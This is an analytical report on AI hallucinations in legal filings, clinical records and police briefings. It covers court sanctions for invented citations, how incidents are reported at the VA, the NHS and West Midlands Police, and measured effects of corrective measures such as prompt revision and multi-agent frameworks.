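The CPS had already apologised for two nonexistent authorities in *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova*, an extradition case. A CPS lawyer put them in a document in 2025, and a junior barrister copied them into another. They were before the court when it decided whether to let the appeal proceed, but nobody noticed that they didn't exist. According to Legal Futures, the junior barrister raised questions internally, shortly before the other side did. Before the court dismissed the appeals, a chief prosecutor told it that CPS managers had reviewed 78 cases handled by the same lawyer. Such a review makes sense because someone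 who has trusted an unchecked AI answer once may well have done so before, and a fine wouldn't uncover any earlier errors.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges can make the same mistake. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case with invented quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had blocked a state law on diversity programmes with an order that named people who were not parties to the case. Both later wrote to Senator Charles Grassley, who published their letters that October. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

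In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's state bar association, Langham (2026) found four judges among the American entries in Charlotin's database for 2025 and another four for 2026 up to 27 July. These numbers are small, but an order, unlike a brief, takes effect as soon as the judge issues it. Lawyers who find an error in an order also have to report it to the judge who will decide their case.

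### How courts respond

An American judge who suspects an invented citation often begins with an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. Many judges then stop at a warning, especially for people without a lawyer. In the January 2026 entries, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received a warning, compared with 5 of the 21 lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found the same leniency in New York. The Law Society of Ireland reports that in an English family case, *D (a child) (recusal)*, the judge found that a self-represented mother had not intended to mislead, but said that everyone must make sure the cases they cite are genuine.

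Fines are mostly modest, but orders to pay opponents' legal fees can be much larger. Vaquill found a dollar amount, which could include both, for 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an order for an Alabama lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time the other side had spent on the fabrications. Opponents have a financial reason to check citations, because they may not recover their costs if they miss the fake ones. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 but awarded the other side nothing because its lawyers hadn't spotted the fake cases either, according to Legal Futures' *AI will hallucinate*.

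Other penalties affect the case itself. A court can strike the faulty filing, and a federal judge in Arizona also removed a lawyer from a Social Security case by revoking the lawyer's permission to appear there. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a brief full of nonexistent cases and false quotations, then dismissed the appeal. The client lost the chance to appeal because of the lawyer's brief. New Mexico's decision to appoint a new lawyer and start again seems fairer to clients, but the other side has to wait and may have to respond twice.

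Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers who file fabricated citations still win because they were right about the law. Even then, the opponent and the court lose time searching for cases that don't exist.

The most serious consequences are professional. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (2026) reports that an English judge referred two solicitors and their firm to the solicitors' regulator in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Ohio's highest court went further in November and suspended a lawyer indefinitely. Her dishonesty about four invented cases was only one reason. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended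 for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts.

A lawyer's response to the error often matters as much as the error itself. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, which candour, delay or blaming others can shift. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that a more forthcoming answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty. A Colorado lawyer who noticed invented cases before a hearing, told nobody and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Couvrette*, the judge called it a cover-up when the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported.

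### Rules on checking citations

According to UNC Law Library, Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". American lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, for example under Rule 11 in the federal courts, but an explicit rule could still help by telling people about this duty before they file. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" rules out citing a real case, with the right name and number, that doesn't support the argument.

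Rules on AI use differ between courts in the United States. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement only on the firm in *Lnu*, for two years. Nebraska's attorney general urged the state's supreme court to adopt a rule like the local federal court's, according to Divorce.law.

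English judges have mostly relied on lawyers' existing duties. In June 2025, the High Court dealt with two cases together, including *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. AP's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp warned lawyers that they could face prosecution if they didn't check their research. The court's options ranged from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Both nonexistent authorities in *Tobosaru* date from June 2025 or later that year. A false citation still reached a CPS decision in April 2026, ten months after the warning.

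Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes another proposal, from Shay Elbaum, that lawyers and self-represented litigants attach a copy of every unpublished case they cite. The filer, rather than the court, would then have to find the case, and would often discover that a fabricated one doesn't exist. The requirement isn't foolproof, since the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies of opinions that ChatGPT had written.

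### Do penalties deter?

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, despite the publicity about *Mata*. AI use grew over the same period and judges became more alert to invented cases, so the rise does not necessarily mean that penalties failed to deter lawyers. There might have been many more entries without them.

Langham's figures, also from Charlotin's database, allow a slightly better test.

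| American entries | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Lawyers risk larger fines than self-represented litigants and can also lose their licence. They accounted for 40% of the entries for the two groups in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If the penalties were a strong deterrent, the lawyers' share should have fallen further as the penalties became better known. The comparison is rough, because AI use may have grown faster among lawyers, which would hide a deterrent effect.

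The share of recorded cases with a monetary sanction halved from 2025 to 2026, although Langham describes the recent sanctions as a crackdown. The 2026 share will probably rise, because some of that year's cases were still open in July. But even in 2025, about four in five recorded cases ended without a monetary sanction, and filers pay nothing if nobody notices their invented citations. Increasing the chance of detection would therefore probably do more to prevent invented citations than raising the largest fines.

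A penalty also deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Aarons told the court that he had expected an accurate summary. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had much less excuse, since he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court fined him $2,500. Masnick reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. If lawyers don't open the cases after a warning about their own brief, they are unlikely to do so because they heard that a stranger was fined.

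Charlotin suggests that better models could explain the fall in cases during 2026 without any deterrence. But progress has been uneven. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its citations than a GPT-4o model from the previous year. The cases also lag behind the technology, because a court may rule months after the filing.

The same newsletter describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require federal courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count than one researcher can assemble, but it wouldn't show how many filings contain errors that nobody caught. To estimate that number, courts could check every citation in a random sample of filings each year. They could also compare the error rate before and after a new rule or a well-publicised penalty.

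## Incident reports and inspections in health care and public services

Unlike court filings, most clinical notes and police briefings have no opposing side to check them. Hospitals and police forces learn about hallucinations mainly when an employee, a patient or an inspector happens to notice one and tells somebody who can act.

### How a report becomes a warning

Hospitals collect error reports so that staff can learn from a mistake on one ward and prevent it on others. If a nurse notices that a chart lists the wrong blood thinner, the nurse corrects the chart and files a report, even if the patient never took the drug, because the reports also cover near misses. A patient safety manager puts the report in a category, such as "medication error", and analysts look for similar reports from other wards and hospitals. If they find ten charts that confuse the same two drugs, they look for the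 cause and send out a warning.

An AI tool's error can be lost at any step of the reporting process. Staff may not notice it, as most of the doctors in the patient-message experiment didn't. Someone who does notice may fix the draft without reporting the error, since correcting drafts is part of the job and hardly feels like an incident. The person who files a report may not know that software wrote the faulty sentence. The safety manager may categorise the report by what happened to the patient, which puts it among ordinary typing mistakes. If nobody has identified the errors as coming from AI, analysts can't find a pattern in them and no warning goes out.

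The losses at each stage of noticing and reporting AI errors multiply. Suppose an AI tool puts the wrong drug in 400 notes a year across a large group of hospitals. If staff notice half of these errors, report one in ten of those they notice and mention AI in one report in five, the reporting system receives 20 reports, and only four mention AI. If the four come from different hospitals, they will look like unrelated mistakes.

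### Chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in clinical information, type an instruction and copy the result into the patient's record.

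The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, began reviewing this use in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an early warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, because it considered the risk too serious to wait for the full report. The inspectors had found that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The officials who introduced the chatbots for clinical use hadn't coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

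VA OIG published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The VA couldn't measure how much clinicians used the chatbots, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs. An internal forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, and 79 of the 135 prompts in it were clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. These figures show that staff wanted the chatbots for clinical work, but they don't measure how many patients' records contain text the chatbots produced.

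Nobody at the VA centrally reviewed the prompts or tested what they produced. The inspectors cited the audit by Asgari and colleagues as evidence that prompts affect error rates. That audit tested a different system, so it can't show how often the VA's chatbots make mistakes.

VA staff report errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the military health service. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

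The lack of reports seems more likely to be due to the reporting form than to an absence of errors worth reporting, given how many people were interested in the chatbots. The form had no category for AI, and the patient safety centre's AI lead told VA OIG that a safety manager might classify an incident by its outcome without identifying the chatbot's part in it. The centre had asked the military health agency in 2025 to add AI to the form's list of causes, but had received no formal decision.

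A new category will help only when the person reporting knows that AI was involved. The VA has no way to tag or trace AI-written text, so a summary looks like any other entry once a doctor has pasted it into the record. If the VA discovered that a popular prompt regularly dropped drug allergies, it couldn't find the notes doctors had written with that prompt. A tag would solve that problem and let analysts compare incidents involving AI-written notes with those involving other notes. It wouldn't always show whether the AI or the doctor made an error, because a doctor may rewrite half of a draft and introduce a new one.

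### Why only the scribe had safeguards

The VA is also piloting an AI scribe, which it treats much more strictly because it has classified the scribe as "high-impact" AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines this as AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. OMB requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to such AI, so the VA has to test the scribe before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train staff and keep a human in charge, among other duties.

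The VA didn't put the chatbots in this class. Its leaders compared them to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for using them properly. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chatbot writes something new, such as a note based on the transcript of a visit. Most of the shared clinical prompts served a similar function to the scribe, so two doctors could produce the same kind of note with different tools, and the safeguards would cover only one of the tools.

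The VA's position has some merit, because staff can also use the same chatbots for emails and meeting notes, which don't need clinical testing. An OMB memo had told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and one VA leader took this to mean pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals. They didn't classify this use as high-impact because AI wasn't the principal basis for their decisions. A doctor who checks every draft could say the same about a chatbot or the scribe. Classifying each use instead of each product would avoid the inconsistency. A clinical note would get the same safeguards whichever tool drafted it, and an email wouldn't need them.

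The VA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations outright and the other in principle, all with a target date of April 2027. It plans to define how staff may use general-purpose chatbots in clinical work, test the tools before deployment, monitor them afterwards and set penalties for misuse. The patient safety centre now has a seat on a committee that assesses AI. It also plans to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system, look for AI's role when it investigates the causes of incidents, and teach staff to report AI errors. The VA promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not say whether these include a tag for AI-written text.

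### Errors that patients found

In England, some of the clearest reports have come from patients. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began studying AI scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 personal accounts. In one, a health professional found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary of their own care. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo, and an error recorded that way gives a hospital no reason to check the software.

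*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more cases from a Healthwatch warning in August. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A test result of "null demyelination" lost the word "null", so it falsely indicated that the patient had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

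An error rate can't be calculated from 44 volunteered stories, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Patients also can't easily report an error as an AI error. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors presumably weren't using one, but patients whose doctors were using one without their knowledge would have had no reason to mention AI when they complained about a wrong letter.

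Healthwatch wants health services to tell patients in advance about scribes and whom to contact if they find a mistake. It also wants regulators to make clear which body should handle problems that the service doesn't resolve. In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's output. The experiments on human checking suggest that this checking would catch fewer errors than patients might hope.

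Australia also has few systematic reports. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, a 2026 discussion paper by a campaign group, says the share of doctors using AI scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Several of its examples come from doctors at a webinar held by Avant, a medical defence organisation. One scribe recorded a patient's breast cancer on the wrong side. Another left the word "not" out of a letter, which then wrongly stated that the patient had epilepsy. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes a scribe recording a neurological examination that never took place. These examples help doctors recognise typical errors, but they can't establish how many notes contain them.

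Digital Rights Watch also states that scribes generally make more mistakes than doctors. In one study it cites, Palm and colleagues found more reports of invented content in a scribe's notes than in doctors' notes. But they tested only one product, so Healthwatch's uncertainty fits the evidence better.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* explains how Australia's medicines and devices regulator decides whether a digital scribe is a medical device. A scribe that only transcribes and translates a conversation into a written record is not a medical device, but one that generates a diagnosis or treatment the doctor never stated is. Digital Rights Watch quotes the regulator's finding that users say scribes frequently propose such diagnoses and treatments. Some vendors may therefore be supplying unapproved devices. Heidi Health, a large scribe company, told the group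 that its rules forbid using the product this way.

Australian Department of Health officials acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings in February, that many AI products such as scribes "have little oversight". Digital Rights Watch wants medical practices to audit their AI-written notes regularly and track the error rates. The audits would also find mistakes that neither the patient nor the doctor had noticed.

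### The diabetes screening invitation

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the invitation presumably resulted from a false entry in the man's medical record. The entry was a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents.

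The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and instead recorded type 2 diabetes, chest pain and probable angina from coronary artery disease, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in Health City.

An employee at the practice spotted the mistake but, according to an NHS representative, got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version instead. The error then went unnoticed until the screening letter arrived. The next day the man had a routine blood test he had already booked. The nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis, and they looked through his history together. He then requested his full record and found that the entry contained the words "generated by Annie AI".

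Without that label, the man might reasonably have blamed a mix-up with another patient's file. A VA patient in his position would have had no such label.

The NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error and said that a person must review every document before filing it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate. Both descriptions are fair, but a report that mentioned only the wrongly saved file would lead the practice to remind its staff to take care, while one that included Annie's summary could prompt Anima to look for "Health Hospital" in other patients' records. Nolan's article mentions no such search and gives no date for a correction, and Anima didn't answer her questions.

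### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, the group decided to bar the visiting fans. After heavy public criticism, it met again on 24 October, this time with a written police report. The report listed a November 2023 match against West Ham as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but the two teams had not played each other.

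The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes most of what followed. A police letter published by UK Parliament gives the date on which the chief constable learned of the AI search.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | The safety group considers the report that cites the invented match. |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", and denies that it came from an AI search. |
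| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. |
| 9 January | Guildford learns that an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot for the research. |
| 12 January | Guildford corrects his evidence in a letter to the MPs. |
| 14 January | The police inspectorate publishes its findings. |

Six weeks passed between the MPs' first question about AI and Guildford's letter confirming that the match had come from Copilot. The inspectorate found out through interviews. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Guildford told the inspectors the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee said the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

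The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, although others in the force already knew. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. This may help explain why nobody told him, since an employee who reports an error by an unauthorised tool also has to admit using it.

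The invented match first appeared in the report a week after the original ban, so it did not cause that ban. But the committee found that a police letter of 10 October also contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and that some of these claims came from an AI search. AI may therefore have influenced the decision on 16 October, though nobody can say by how much.

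Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The report also said 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200, and Guildford later described the larger figure as a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, with officers giving too much weight to whatever supported the view they already held. Some material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly validated it.

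Guildford retired in January. According to The JC, his temporary successor suspended Copilot "until further notice" and announced training for the force. In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) said it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. In September, the inspectorate called for a government review of public safety at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

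### What each reporting channel catches

Medical devices have the strongest legal reporting requirements. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. In the UK, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and staff and patients can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. But these duties apply only to products that count as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't, and in the United States neither does an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

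The regulatory status of scribes in the UK is confusing. Stanciuc reports that 27 are in use in the English health service and that the MHRA has not classified them as medical devices. Manufacturers can still register a product themselves in Class I, the lowest-risk class, as Anima did with Annie. In July 2025, a professor of medical informatics told Nolan that most of the products in common use had been registered this way. But Digital Rights Watch cites a 2026 study of 118 scribes available to British clinicians, in which only nine claimed to be Class I devices. Both claims could be right if a few registered products have most of the users.

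In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that includes voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. VA OIG lists this reporting as one of seven elements of responsible use. Blinding removes identifying details, so a hospital can share an embarrassing near miss without being named. Such reporting could cover chatbots and scribes whether or not they are medical devices. However, hospitals can choose not to take part, and investigators may be unable to go back and ask what happened.

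Public databases of AI incidents cover every industry but depend heavily on news coverage and can repeat its mistakes. For example, the summary of one OECD entry, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), is marked as AI-generated and says that police used Copilot to draft the report and that the false information led to the ban. However, the inspectorate attributed only a search to Copilot, and the ban came before the report. Such databases are useful for finding incidents, but researchers should check the original documents before counting incidents by cause.

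Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone may have died as a result. As of December 2026, the requirement has no practical effect on hospitals' or police forces' AI systems, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For medical devices already covered by EU reporting rules, the AI Act will require extra reports only about breaches of fundamental rights.

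One reporting duty under the Act already applies. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. But developers can report only the incidents they know about, and a hospital may correct a note without telling the developer. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, such as death or serious damage to health, or a breach of fundamental rights. A false diabetes diagnosis that a nurse caught at a blood test would probably not qualify.

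| Channel | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reporting system | Errors and near misses that staff notice | AI errors filed under their outcome |
| Medical-device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | General-purpose chatbots, many scribes and most near misses |
| Voluntary blinded reports | Near misses that hospitals don't want to publicise | Events at hospitals that don't take part |
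| Patient complaints | Errors in letters and records that patients read | Omissions, and AI use that nobody disclosed |
| Public incident databases | Cases that reach the news | Errors that staff correct privately |
| EU AI Act reports | Serious harm that developers know about | Near misses, and most professional uses until the high-risk rules apply |
| Inspections | Missing safeguards and undisclosed AI use | Errors in places that nobody inspects |

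### What a useful report contains

An incident report that contains only "the AI made a mistake" gives an investigator almost no useful information. The incidents at the London practice and West Midlands Police suggest which details matter.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The product, its version and the date | The supplier may since have changed the model. |
| The task, the instruction and the source material | Investigators can repeat the request and see whether the error recurs. |
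| The exact wrong text, the correct fact and the evidence for it | The supplier can tell a hallucination from an omission and search for similar cases. |
| Who noticed the error, when and how | The organisation learns which checks work. |
| Whether anyone signed, sent or acted on the text | This separates near misses from errors that affected someone. |
| Who received the text and who has corrected their copy | A false diagnosis can survive in another organisation's files. |

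A good report on the screening incident would include Annie's summary and the hospital's original document. It would also record that an employee caught the error but then saved the wrong version, and that the screening service needed a correction.

Few busy clinicians will record the software version, the instruction and the draft by hand. A button inside the scribe or chatbot could save these automatically, so that the user only has to mark the wrong sentence. Because reports will often include confidential patient information, the full report should stay with the hospital's safety team, which can send the supplier a version without names.

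Analysts also need to know how many documents each tool produced. Twenty reports about a scribe that wrote a million notes are less worrying than five about one that wrote a thousand. But the number of reports per note isn't an error rate, because some hospitals are far more willing to report errors than others. If the VA's count of AI-related reports rises from zero to several hundred after it adds the new category, the most likely explanation will be that staff have begun to report errors that were already happening.

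## Before-and-after evidence on corrective measures

Once an organisation confirms that an AI tool has invented something, it has to repair the damage and make a repeat less likely. Take a hypothetical hospital where a pharmacist notices that an AI scribe has recorded a penicillin allergy for a patient who never mentioned one. The hospital should work through these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Stop or limit the function. The hospital could switch off the scribe's allergy field and keep the rest. It should do this first, because finding the cause may take weeks.
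2. Correct the record and tell the people affected. They include the patient and everyone who received a copy of the note, such as the GP.
3. Search for other cases. The Crown Prosecution Service did this when it reviewed 78 cases handled by one lawyer. The VA would struggle to, because it can't tell which notes contain AI-written text.
4. Find the cause. Staff can replay the recording, if they still have it, to see whether the patient's answer was inaudible, the software misheard it or the doctor introduced the error while editing.
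5. Change the system or the way staff use it.
6. Retest it on the old failures, and also on consultations it used to handle correctly, because a fix for one error can cause another.
7. Keep sampling notes, because a vendor's next update may undo the fix.

### Hazard logs and the NHS standards

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official page for DCB0160, that standard applies from deployment through maintenance until the organisation retires the system. DCB0129 requires developers to assess the clinical risks of their product and present the findings to the adopter. According to NHS guidance, health services can't use a product that fails DCB0129.

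Both standards cover health software whether or not it counts as a medical device, so they apply even to scribes that are not regulated as devices. But they predate AI scribes, and a consultation on improving the standards closed in September 2026.

The developer keeps a hazard log of faults in the product, and the hospital keeps one that adds local risks, such as a noisy clinic or a scribe with no access to the patient's existing record. The example below shows how the hospital might record the invented allergy. The numbers are made up, but the severity and likelihood ratings follow the scheme that Asgari and colleagues adapted from medical-device safety.

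| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note lists a drug allergy that the patient doesn't have. |
| Possible causes | The answer was inaudible, the software misheard a drug name, or the template demands an entry. |
| Possible harm | A doctor withholds the best antibiotic from a patient with sepsis, who dies. |
| Severity | Major (death of one patient) |
| Existing control | The doctor reads and signs the note. |
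| Likelihood before the change | Low (12 of 600 sampled notes, or 2%) |
| New controls | The scribe writes "not discussed" or "inaudible" when the transcript contains no answer. The software also compares the entry with the patient's existing allergy list and shows the doctor any difference. |
| Retest | The 12 consultations behind the old errors, then 600 new notes |
| Likelihood after the change | Very low (none in 600 new notes) |
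| Remaining risk | Severity is still major, because the new controls make the error rarer but no less dangerous. |
| Owner and next review | The clinical safety officer reviews the entry after any new report or change of model. |

The first new control is a form of abstention, so it works only if the template allows a blank answer. Asgari and colleagues tested prompts that included the instruction "always document if drug allergies are present or not". A rule like this should reduce omissions, but it could also lead a model to record an answer that nobody gave.

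The likelihood categories are too broad for rare but serious errors. "Very low" covers every rate below 1%, so a scribe that writes 10,000 notes a month could invent an allergy in 90 of them and still get the best rating. The hospital should record the measured rate and sample size beside the category.

### Rewriting the instructions

Changing the prompt is usually the easiest fix, and Asgari and colleagues measured how well it works. The table shows three of their comparisons, with 25 GPT-4 notes for each version.

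| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed format and style rules | 4 → 1 major | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| A separate step to extract facts before writing | 4 → 25 major | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for notes in a structured data format | 4 → 3 in total | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The rules in the first row required the model to keep quantities, include important negative findings (such as "no fever") and mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. The older prompt included the line "Every decision you take is life or death", which the better prompt left out. So specific instructions about content may help more than dramatic warnings, although the researchers made too many changes at once to show which ones mattered.

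The extraction step made every kind of error more common, probably because the model wrote the note from the extracted list and couldn't recover anything the first step had lost or distorted. A later template-based method also produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than the best earlier prompt. If the company hadn't counted errors before and after, it might have released either change as an improvement.

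The evidence that revising the prompts reduced omissions is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced hallucinations. If two prompts were equally good and produced five major hallucinations between them, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen by chance about 38% of the time. A fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be explained by chance. But the researchers revised their prompts after seeing the errors on a small set of mock consultations, then tested the new prompts on the same kind of material, so some of the gain may not carry over to other patients. The results also come only from GPT-4, an old model, and prompts that suit it may not suit its successors.

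### Splitting the work into steps

A more elaborate fix divides a task between several AI components, each with a narrow job. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, did this for stroke, where doctors have to choose quickly between dissolving a clot with drugs, removing it mechanically and giving standard medical treatment. One component summarised the patient's case. Another took the model through four diagnostic steps based on clinical guidelines. The last restricted the answer to one of the three treatments or a finding that the patient had not had this type of stroke.

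The researchers compared six language models with and without this framework on real cases from two Chinese hospitals and on published case reports. They counted a case as a failure if the output contained any hallucination or omission.

| Measure | Model alone | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a hallucination (average of six models) | 33.6% | 20.6% |
| Cases with an omission (average of six models) | 38.5% | 24.5% |
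| Clinical safety rating out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.01 |
| Correct treatment, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 83.0% |

Hallucinations and omissions both fell by more than a third, so the framework didn't reduce one by increasing the other. But one case in five still contained a hallucination. With the framework, DeepSeek-R1, the best model, had hallucinations in 10.9% of cases and omissions in 14.7%. Yan and colleagues suggest that such rates may be acceptable for a tool that only supports a doctor's decision. That seems optimistic, because the treatment can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient and doctors in other experiments often followed wrong advice.

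It is also unclear which component reduced the hallucinations, because Yan and colleagues tested the components separately only for their effect on accuracy. Guided reasoning raised the accuracy of treatment choices by 5 to 6 percentage points and the fixed list of options raised it by about 4, while the summary added less than 1. For identifying the cause of the stroke, the summary raised accuracy by 4 points, but the fixed list lowered it by 5. A hospital therefore can't assume that a component that helps with one decision will help with another.

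Twelve doctors also took part in a prospective experiment, in which AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 73.1% to 88.6%. But the experiment compared doctors with and without AI, so it can't show whether the reduction in hallucinations affected their decisions. It also excluded patients with incomplete information, for whom a model is probably most likely to guess. Yan and colleagues list further safeguards, such as checking for reasons not to give a drug and deferring when information is missing, but they haven't tested these in live care.

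### Taking the model out of the task

In October 2024, three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the notes that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that during development the model sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

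The developers first changed the prompts to tell the model to use only the data it received and to introduce no new values. They also required a nurse to review and confirm every note. But they judged the remaining risk "clinically unacceptable", so they stopped using the model for vital signs. The software now copies the temperature, pulse and blood pressure straight from the nursing record to the screen.

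Chen and colleagues don't give an error rate before or after the change, but this fix needs less statistical evidence than the others because a language model can't invent a temperature it never handles. Ordinary software could still show the wrong patient's data, but hospitals have long experience of testing for that. The same argument applies to other numbers, but the hospitals were less consistent with those. The published prompts still have the model extract blood glucose readings and laboratory results, and flag abnormal results. The researchers found the model more reliable at summarising the text of radiology and examination reports, but they didn't measure this either.

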